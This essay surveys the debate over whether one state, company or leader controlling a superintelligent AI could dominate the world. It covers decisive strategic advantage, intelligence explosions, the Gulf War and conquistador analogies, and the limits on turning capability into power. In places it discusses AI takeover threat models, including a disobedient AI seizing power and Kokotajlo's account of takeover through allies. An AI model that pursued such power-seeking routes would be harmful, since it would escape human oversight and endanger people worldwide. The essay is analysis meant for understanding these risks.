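# Could one actor with a superintelligent AI dominate the world against rival governments, firms and AI systems?

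## What world domination and a decisive advantage mean

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought, including scientific research and strategy. No such system exists yet. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal writes that one is perhaps three to five years away if larger models, more data and more computing power keep improving AI. Many leaders of AI companies expect this improvement to continue, but other researchers are more sceptical. Some writers on strategy think the first state or company to control a superintelligence could take over the world, while others think rival governments, armies and AI systems would stop it.

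In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI on a par with the most competent humans, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). It is less clear what the winner would gain. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, complains that most people who call for such a race never explain how the winner would turn a lead into lasting control.

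Suppose a company completes a superintelligence in March, and its closest competitor, in another country, will match that system in November. The company's system is part of the frontier, the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, whether or not they have been released to the public. The company's lead, the calendar time a rival needs to reach the leader's present capability, is eight months. The competitor will still trail in November because the company will have made further progress by then. Leads among the top American companies have been shorter. Cotra (2026) wrote in June, in *Could a company overpower nations?*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stayed within a few months of one another.

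The value of an eight-month lead depends on how fast technology is advancing. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research so much that progress feeds on itself. Shulman (2011) argued that a rival only a few months behind might then be many technological generations behind. But diffusion, the spread of a capability to others through imitation, staff moves, trade, publication or theft, can shrink a lead. Theft alone might erase it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that current security cannot keep state spies from stealing a trained model, and a thief skilled enough to run and improve the stolen copy has caught up.

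Conversion time is the calendar time needed to turn better AI into usable military, economic or political power. Suppose the superintelligence designs a far better missile interceptor in its first week. Someone still has to build the factories, test the interceptor and train the crews. If that takes two years, the competitor will have its own superintelligence for the last sixteen months and can use that time to develop countermeasures.

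### Domination, catastrophe and the power to stop everyone else

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate its main term, "decisive strategic advantage". An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage required changes over time, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. World domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, since the dominant actor may have to be safe from everyone else's attacks, including future ones.

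A decisive advantage might lead to a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that enough people adopted and enforced on the rest. It could therefore come about without a conqueror, and an actor could hold a decisive advantage for years without creating one. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but this leaves open whether any one company or state would impose it.

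Complete domination is too demanding a threshold for some purposes. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) proposes a weaker one, the major strategic advantage, which is an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe here means serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. Sotala had in mind AI systems acting against their makers, but the threshold also fits human actors, and several of them have arguably passed it. Sotala notes that anyone who can order the use of a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with only human intelligence. Several governments are in that position, and none of them rules the others. The literature contains a good deal of evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe, but this is not yet evidence that the person directing the AI could govern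 anybody.

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale finds Bostrom's endpoint too vague to check and proposes a test instead. An actor has a decisive advantage if it could, acting alone, halt all others' development of technology stronger than its own while continuing its own development, and if it plausibly has the political will to do so. Pimpale reasons that if AI takes months or years to go from human level to strong superintelligence, several projects will probably advance together, and no single invention will necessarily put one of them out of the others' reach. But an actor that can permanently stop the others' development and continue its own will eventually dominate, however small its initial lead.

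Pimpale departs from Bostrom by including will in the definition. Bostrom separated the ability to dominate from the willingness to try, but Pimpale argues that a weapon its owner would never use, even in retaliation, hardly counts as an advantage. For example, a terrorist group might accept using a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares an immune few, while a democratic nation would not, so only the group could gain a decisive advantage from it. An actor can also gain a decisive advantage without war. An enforceable treaty that put advanced AI development into one joint laboratory, with heavy penalties for defectors, would count as a decisive advantage for the countries leading it.

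Halting rivals is a good criterion because it is concrete. We can ask whether a proposed weapon or strategy would shut down every competing project and keep it shut down. Including willingness to act in the definition seems less helpful, because willingness depends on the consequences. A government that rejects conquest because it would kill millions might reconsider if almost no one would die, which some people expect superintelligence to make possible. The argument is easier to follow if willingness stays a separate question.

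### Being strongest, winning, choosing to win, and staying on top

Writers on this subject often conflate four conditions: being the richest or strongest actor, being able to defeat every rival, choosing to defeat them, and keeping control afterwards.

Nobody today is close to dominating the world through size alone. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. Even actors far stronger than a particular opponent have often failed to make it obey. According to Mateusz, the United States was stronger than its opponents by every measure in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but still failed to get the political order it wanted. Mateusz also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants live with stone-age technology and have violently repelled outsiders' attempts at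 contact. The island is weak evidence because outsiders have had almost nothing to gain there, as Mateusz partly concedes. The outcomes of the wars depended on how much the United States was willing to sacrifice as well as on what it was able to do, and a superintelligence might reduce the sacrifice needed.

A harder case is a hegemon with half the world's output and the best army on Earth, facing a small state that has a few dozen nuclear warheads on missiles, some of which the hegemon cannot find. The hegemon could destroy the small state but would lose several cities, so it cannot make the state shut down an AI laboratory that the state is determined to keep. Pimpale draws the general rule that an advantage is not decisive if the victim is still able and willing to retaliate painfully, because the threat of retaliation deters the stronger side from using it. The hegemon still has a strong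 negotiating position, and may be certain to win a war, though with terrible losses. Mateusz treats both as advantages short of a decisive one.

If the hegemon had a perfect defence against those missiles, it would meet the condition of being able to win, at least against this opponent. It might still choose not to use that advantage, because governments dislike risk, answer to voters and sometimes have scruples. The United States, for example, did not use its nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 to impose a world government.

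Suppose a company has an AI that can damage every computer network in the world. It would easily pass Sotala's threshold if enough hospitals, power stations and water systems went down. But the company would not govern anyone. It would have no police or courts, and a government could enter the buildings where its staff work. Pimpale distinguishes between public and covert capabilities. A public capability, such as a known nuclear arsenal, still works when everyone knows about it, so its owner can use it to make threats. Usually only states can hold one. A covert capability, such as Pimpale's example of a secret drone swarm held by an AI laboratory, stops being useful once the state finds out about it. The company's power over the networks is mostly covert. The authorities could seize its computers if it announced this power, and using it would wreck systems that the company's own customers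 and suppliers depend on.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point about wealth in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its productive assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. His one exception was a rapid jump in capability that took the world by surprise.

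An actor that achieved world domination would still have to keep it. Bostrom thought that a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenger. Nobody has built technologies that can do this, and defeating foreign rivals would not provide them. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a survey of expert statements, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) remark that a state that won an AI race might not remain stable at home.

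### Company, leader or state

In this debate, a single actor is a person, small group, company or state that controls the AI and acts as one. These actors start from very different positions. A state has territory, taxes, an army and possibly nuclear weapons, and its main obstacle is other states. A head of government commands these resources only within limits set by law, colleagues and the next election. A company may have the AI and most of the people who understand it. Segal describes private laboratories as increasingly rivalling nation-states in power and reach, but each is under some government's jurisdiction.

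The estimates in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, show the difference clearly. Torges defines control as deciding where civilization goes in the long run and being impossible for anyone else to dislodge. Assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend, Torges puts the chance that fewer than 25 people gain such control at about 23%. Most of that probability comes from routes that involve a head of government. The total for routes that involve only the leader of an AI company is lower, at about 8%, mainly because a company must first get past its own government. Torges also puts the chance that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage at about 70%, and uses that figure to estimate the others.

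Torges makes plain that these are guesses. They are gut estimates, partly run through a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the total adds the midpoints of wide ranges. The gap between 70% and 23% is still instructive, because a country could dominate the world while its own parliament, courts and voters continued to divide power among themselves. That might be little comfort to foreigners, but it is a different outcome from rule by one person, and an argument that a country could dominate the world does not necessarily show that one person could.

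### An obedient AI, and two views of what it could do

The question of whether one actor could dominate the world rests on the large assumption that the AI does what its controller wants. Rendall and colleagues say that a state with a decisive advantage could turn the anarchy of international relations into a hierarchy, but warn that a superintelligence beyond human control might end up at the top. They call any analysis that ignores this possibility drastically incomplete. Assuming obedience does not remove the danger, but it lets us consider separately what people could do with the AI if they kept control of it.

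Arguments about rogue AI remain partly useful under that assumption. Torges reasons that the capabilities that would let a disobedient AI take over could let the controller of an obedient one do the same. This seems right about the AI's abilities but less so about the controller, because the police can arrest the controller.

If we assume the AI obeys, two views remain, which a survey by Amadori and colleagues calls the "dominance doctrine" and the "replacement doctrine". Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. They expect the leader to then develop new weapons and defences, neutralize its opponents easily, and maintain an order that no one can challenge. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to do much of humanity's work faster and more cheaply, but not to produce any military technology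 that lets one actor prevail over all the rest.

But one can believe in a very powerful superintelligence and still doubt that it would bring domination. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle against the countermeasures available to a nuclear-armed state. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. The opposing view is therefore better stated as the broader claim that rivals and countervailing institutions would together prevent domination. These institutions are the governments, courts, armed forces, alliances, firms and markets able to check an actor's power. Mateusz separates the claim that an AI conferring a decisive advantage is possible at all from the claim that a state could get one soon, in the world as it is. Mateusz doubts the second more than the first, and the second is also where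 the two sides have the most to argue about.

People disagree about how far ahead the leader could get, how long the lead could last, and whether a rival's weaker AI could hold off a stronger one. They also disagree about how much power over people and territory an actor could gain by hacking, whether nuclear weapons would still deter, and whether frightened rivals would attack the leader's project before it was ready. A state might also try to win without fighting, by outgrowing every other economy. A company or a president would first have to overcome the checks on their power at home.

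## The case that a lead in superintelligence would be enough

Supporters of this view seldom write their argument out step by step. At its strongest it has four premises:

1. AI that does AI research speeds up its own improvement, so the leader's AI pulls further ahead of its rivals' AI.
2. An AI that is far better at solving problems in general can produce better weapons, more wealth and more political influence.
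3. The leader can turn its AI into power before rivals copy the AI or find a defence, so conversion time is shorter than the lead.
4. The leader is willing to use its advantage against everyone else.

The leader could dominate the world if it chose to, provided that the premises about research, conversion and timing all hold.

Different authors rely on different premises. Bostrom's case depends mostly on AI improving itself, though he also discusses whether a leader would act. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, relies on the leader turning research into weapons faster than rivals can respond. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to make the case without assuming a sudden jump in AI. His argument depends on the leader keeping its discoveries secret for long enough, and he leaves aside whether the leader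 would act.

### How self-improving AI could widen a gap

If AI capability doubles once a year, a leader six months ahead of its rival has an AI about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader's AI 64 times as capable. No existing scale gives "64 times as capable" a precise meaning, but these rough numbers illustrate Shulman's point that even a short lead can matter.

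In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the usual gap between competitors with the length of the "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts, and a head start of a few months may be enough to suppress all competitors. If takeoff lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or a few years, Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible.

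To judge how large the gaps between competitors tend to be, Bostrom compiled a table of strategically important technologies and the years in which countries acquired them. For five of these races, the first two countries were as follows:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
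| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

A two-week takeoff would be shorter than all of these gaps, but a two-year takeoff would be shorter than only two of them. None of the leaders in the table came to dominate the world. The Soviet Union and the United States were spending enormous sums to catch up with each other, so the gaps might be longer where the follower is less determined.

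Self-improvement widens a project's lead only once the AI is doing most of the improving, a point Bostrom calls the "crossover". In her reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace remarked that before crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

A small project would also need to grow a great deal before it could dominate the world. Christiano calculated in the same discussion that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times more productive and still account for only a modest share of world output. Another participant answered that the team would not have to outproduce the world if it could defeat the world's main armies, but Christiano thought a 1,000-fold increase would still leave it smaller than those armies. He acknowledged that if the capacity to do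 AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01% to 90%. He considered this unlikely, and even less likely if people saw it coming.

### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) made the military version of the argument and reached a large audience in technology and government. Pimpale credits it with much of the influence that the idea of a decisive advantage now has on AI policy.

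Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, had dug in, and had about as many troops, tanks and guns as the coalition. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors, stealth and aircraft.

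He then argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists and engineers might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a similar estimate for technology in general, a century of progress in a few years. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years amounts to the 20 or 30 years that separated the two sides in the Gulf. A one-year lead amounts to only ten years, and an eight-month lead to less than seven. Matching the Gulf gap would therefore require either a longer lead than the few months that have separated the top American companies, or a speed-up of much more than tenfold. Aschenbrenner allows for such a speed-up, writing that in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months could separate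 roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

The time it takes to turn a technological lead into weapons also weakens the Gulf War comparison, because the coalition's tanks and aircraft had been in production for years and it had months to ship them to the Gulf. Aschenbrenner expects robots to staff factories, economies to grow by tens of percent a year, and the leader to make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Growth that fast would not by itself make a short lead decisive. If two equal economies both grow at 30% a year and one starts a year earlier, the one that started first will be 30% larger.

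Iraq also could not seriously harm American cities. The coalition wanted only to free Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein governed Iraq for another twelve years. Dozens of countries joined the coalition and no great power fought on Iraq's side, whereas an actor trying to dominate the world would have to expect the great powers to oppose it. The war is good evidence that a force with a technological lead of a few decades can defeat a large army with few losses of its own. But we can learn very little from it about fighting a country with nuclear weapons, which could still destroy the winner's capital after losing 3,000 tanks in four days.

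Aschenbrenner knows this and argues separately that superintelligence would defeat nuclear forces. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones to disable weapons before launch, and much better defences to stop any remaining missiles. As evidence from a real conflict, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel with some 300 missiles, 99% of which Israel, the United States and their allies intercepted. If the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1% would have caused about three nuclear explosions. His claim about nuclear powers is a forecast about technology, and the Gulf War provides almost no evidence for it.

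### A decisive lead from gradual progress

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single project could gain the ability to dominate the world even if AI advances gradually and in many places at once, as many people who doubt that one actor could get far enough ahead expect. He accepted Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain this ability.

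Kokotajlo began with history, guessing that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest country would have stood 400 Elo points above the entire world of thirty years earlier. On the Elo scale, which chess players use, a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. One of his examples is Germany in 1939 against the whole world in 1910. At sea, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough in future.

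No country has had a thirty-year lead over all the others since the Industrial Revolution began. Kokotajlo acknowledged that there were always several advanced powers keeping one another in check, but he thought an AI project could keep secrets better than a national economy. Britain tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. An AI project would have to keep its discoveries inside one organization for only a few years. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

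In his simple model, every project makes discoveries, publishes some and hoards the rest, and everyone can use what is public. The project with the largest hoard then has more knowledge than any other, even though the rest of the world combined discovers far more. If knowledge also speeds up discovery, the leader's hoard grows faster than anyone else's.

The other projects could pool their work and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be hard to form, because AI progress depends on rare talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would just be another project with a decisive advantage. He concedes a lot here, since an alliance of many governments and companies may not act as one and is very different from a single actor dominating the world.

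Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 300 discoveries that its rivals lack, and the rivals make 100 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If the rivals speed up to 1,000 a year, they can make those 300 discoveries in less than four months, and the leader would need 3,000 that they lack to stay three years ahead.

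Whether a project can build a lead in superintelligence depends on where its progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, three seconds apart. If each car relies on its own engine, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If a strong wind, representing discoveries that everyone can use, provides 90% of the acceleration and pushes both cars equally, the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

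Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely progress is shared. He still held that the necessary lead gets shorter as progress speeds up. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and easily win a war, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he had imagined a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting it.

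The revised argument is better than the original because it depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own unpublished work, and we can look for evidence of this. A company that published nothing and used its own unreleased AI for most of its research would resemble the car that relies on its own engine.

### Cortés, Pizarro and the size of the advantage

Kokotajlo has also argued that the advantage itself could be quite small. His *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) retells three early sixteenth-century conquests.

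Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, and set out to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. He found allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, gained entry to the capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor hostage. In 1520 a revolt drove him out with heavy losses. He returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and took the city.

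Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised the emperor a peaceful meeting, ambushed him there, and gave orders through him for months before killing him. Some Inca generals then helped Pizarro take the capital, though the Spanish took decades to gain full control. The third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. By 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, in several battles against enemies with more cannon.

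Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors had somewhat better technology and much more experience of dealing with unfamiliar peoples. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as a diplomatic process. A conqueror wins a small battle, gains allies and uses them in the next one, so he never has to be stronger than everyone at once. Someone with a superintelligence might likewise start as the best-advised party in a conflict among humans. Kokotajlo was thinking of an AI that seizes power for itself, but the same reasoning applies to a human who follows the AI's advice.

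Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox devastated both empires, and in Peru it set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo at first added the caveat that his lesson held at least "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories. In *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, he reports that Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, and that it killed many of his allies as well as his enemies. Afonso had no help from disease. These are fair points, but Kokotajlo puts Cortés's chance of winning without the epidemic only at more than 10%, and possibly more than 50%. That estimate is too uncertain to justify dropping the caveat, especially for Peru.

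Cortés's local allies also mattered, since only about one in a hundred attackers at the final siege of Tenochtitlan was Spanish. One of Kokotajlo's critics argued that Cortés and Pizarro brought down new and very unpopular empires by joining those empires' enemies, and that the Spanish did much less well against the Maya, who had no single ruler to capture. Others noted that the Spanish left many local rulers in place and took a very long time to establish direct control. Kokotajlo answers that using other people's armies is exactly how he expects a takeover to work. I find this persuasive as an account of how a small group might win, but it makes the outcome depend on people who could have refused to help. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, did not know that the Spanish would later break their treaties.

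The hardest objection for Kokotajlo is that the victims didn't know what to expect. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before sailing, while the Incas had never heard of the conquest of Mexico. They walked unarmed into an ambush and then obeyed their emperor while he was a captive. Kokotajlo concedes that if the Aztecs had been able to watch the Spanish in Europe and the Caribbean for twenty years beforehand, they would probably have crushed Cortés and much larger invasions after him. Today's governments are watching the AI race closely, and many have capable AI of their own. A superintelligence might still surprise them with methods nobody has seen, as the Spanish surprised the Incas. But the conquests are evidence of what a small advantage can do against isolated and uninformed opponents, and the leader in AI will face few opponents like that.

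### Would the leader act?

People who doubt that an actor in the lead would use its advantage usually cite the American nuclear monopoly. Pimpale recounts that several American hawks, including senior officers, called for a preventive war against the Soviet Union before it could retaliate effectively. Eisenhower rejected the idea, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." A member of Grace's reading group added that a government would probably decline an even chance of world hegemony or destruction.

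Superintelligence might change both calculations. Aschenbrenner expects that an actor with a lead of a couple of years could destroy a rival's military power without significant casualties of its own, though he does not estimate the rival's casualties. Pimpale argues that a leader willing to dominate would have a strong reason to take the first opportunity, since waiting gives competitors time to catch up.

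A leader might seek to dominate its rivals for reasons other than conquest. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "pivotal act" for using an obedient AI to halt all competing projects that might be unsafe. Kokotajlo imagined a project with a decisive advantage that chose not to take over the world and instead helped the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AI development. A leader that could enforce such a ban while continuing its own work would still meet Pimpale's test for a decisive advantage. A frightened government might be more willing to enforce a ban like this than to start a war.

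### Who holds the view now

Few prominent people say outright that one actor could rule the world, but many assume something close to it. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority", which Mateusz treats as equivalent to a decisive advantage. Amodei's plan also relied on persuasion, since the coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which Pimpale quotes, describes a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Dominance in AI is a weaker goal than dominance over other countries, and it is unclear from the phrase which of the two the administration expects.

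People who worry about the outcome are often more explicit. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as one of the main dangers of an intelligence explosion. The introduction to a September 2025 interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, warns that a few AI minds could end up controlling "the robot armies" and the information people see.

Some opponents of an AI race share its advocates' premise that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, assumes this, according to Mateusz. It concludes that racing is self-defeating, partly because a rival that believed the premise would have reason to strike first. The best-known proposal to deter such races by threatening sabotage also accepts, as Pimpale notes, that a decisive advantage is possible in theory.

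Kokotajlo now works to prevent the outcome he once tried to show was possible. His group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In 2026 the group published an alternative, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which 80,000 Hours describes in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, verify compliance, and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the two countries would also be extremely open about their AI research. Much of the plan concerns AI that nobody can control, but it also calls for spreading the technology's power widely, which would matter even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

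## The case that rivals and institutions would prevent it

Many people who expect AI to become extremely capable doubt that its owner could use it to control everyone else. They argue that a clever AI does not by itself make anyone powerful, that better planning helps less and less in an unpredictable world, and that an army that wins its battles may still be unable to govern the people it has beaten.

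### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known account of the gap between what an AI can do and what its owner can get done with it. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

A passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) calls intelligence a slippery concept and divides it into capability and power, which it defines as the ability to modify one's environment. For example, an AI could be a better negotiator than any living diplomat but be of no use at a peace conference if its owner could not get in.

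In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. These limits include laws, slow-moving organizations and the need for other people's cooperation. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea, but their point about outside limits would apply to a superintelligence too.

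Much of their evidence concerns how slowly people adopt new technology. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them each day, though use rose sharply once GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

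The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to a similar view after he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains and was asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) concludes that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, while Richard Trevithick died in poverty despite inventing the high-pressure steam engine.

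Trevithick's story also supports the view that one actor could dominate. Patel adds that Britain had a great many people like Trevithick, and that they helped it build a global empire. Their technical skill gave power to the state rather than to the inventors themselves. A government with a superintelligence would have something like millions of Trevithicks who work for nothing and never leave. One of Patel's readers similarly objected that thousands of near-identical copies of an AI with the same goals would resemble a very well-coordinated organization more than a lone genius. Patel's argument therefore casts more doubt on an AI company's ability to dominate the world than on a major power's.

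### Knowledge that is hard to collect

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that AI would not produce a singleton. He expected "a pluralistic and competitive economy" not very different from today's. Much of the knowledge needed to do anything important, he wrote, is in the heads and private databases of millions of people and organizations. Some of it is tacit, meaning that the people who have it cannot put it into words. Many companies would therefore run their own AIs on their own data, and no single AI would have all of it.

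Lee also thought physical testing would slow everyone down. A million AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people could design a rocket very quickly, but someone would still have to build and launch it. Simulations are of limited help because engineers have to simplify them and can only check the simplifications by testing a real rocket. A supplier might also deliver a part that doesn't match its specification.

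One reader answered that architects can get a skyscraper right at the first attempt because they know enough from past buildings. A superintelligence could likewise learn a lot from old test data and run its remaining tests in parallel. Lee is probably right that some physical testing will always be necessary, but this only sets a minimum for conversion time. If the leader needs three test flights where its rivals need thirty, testing will lengthen its lead.

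### The fastest adopters

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written mainly by Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*. The reply argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast a technology spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. Hospitals were slow to buy prediction tools, but in one study 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to make clinical decisions, often without involving their hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that many such figures include trivial uses like transcribing dictated notes. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

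Alexander and his colleagues reply that slow adoption by doctors matters little for world domination, because they care mostly about AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models in their research. In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. This is a good reply to the evidence about slow adoption, because an actor trying to dominate the world would need AI to be adopted only in its own laboratories, weapons factories and armed forces, not in hospitals or air traffic control.

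Factories are the hardest part, as Alexander and his colleagues partly concede. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo suggested converting car factories to make robots, much as governments converted civilian industry in wartime. Superintelligences in a data centre could steer the robots, or coach unskilled workers through each task over their phones. Ford began building its wartime bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, in the spring of 1941 and did not reach its target of one bomber an hour until 1944. Superintelligent managers would presumably be faster, but they would have to be more than four times as fast to finish within an eight-month lead. The AI company would also need the car companies to cooperate, and unlike a wartime government, it cannot compel them to.

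The two sides disagree most about whether a superintelligence could get around institutions. Alexander and his colleagues expect AI companies to use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) compares such hopes to alchemy, with AI as a magical solvent for human institutions. Neither side has much direct evidence, because no one has yet used a superintelligence to influence a bureaucracy.

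Narayanan and Kapoor admitted in 2025 that their thesis might fail, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a leading machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) repeated that their framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improving AI as the example. He still denied that any milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. The exception matters here because an intelligence explosion, driven by self-improving AI, is the situation in which Bostrom and Aschenbrenner expect one actor to pull far ahead.

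The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the claim that AI will soon improve itself from the claims that this will quickly produce superintelligence and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. A sceptic could accept that self-improvement and superintelligence are coming and still think that factories, laws and armies will take years to change.

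### Planning in a chaotic world

Even without manufacturing delays, an AI might not be much better than people at long-range strategy. Barak and Edelman argued this in 2022 in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They wrote that chess, where no human can now compete with a program running on an ordinary laptop, is a misleading example because the human player has to do without a computer. People resisting an AI in the real world would use every tool they had, including AI.

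One thought experiment involves two competing firms. The first has a human chief executive with AI engineers and AI advisers, and the second is run entirely by AI. Since both have excellent AI engineers, the second firm wins easily only if AI is also much better at setting long-term strategy than a human with AI advisers.

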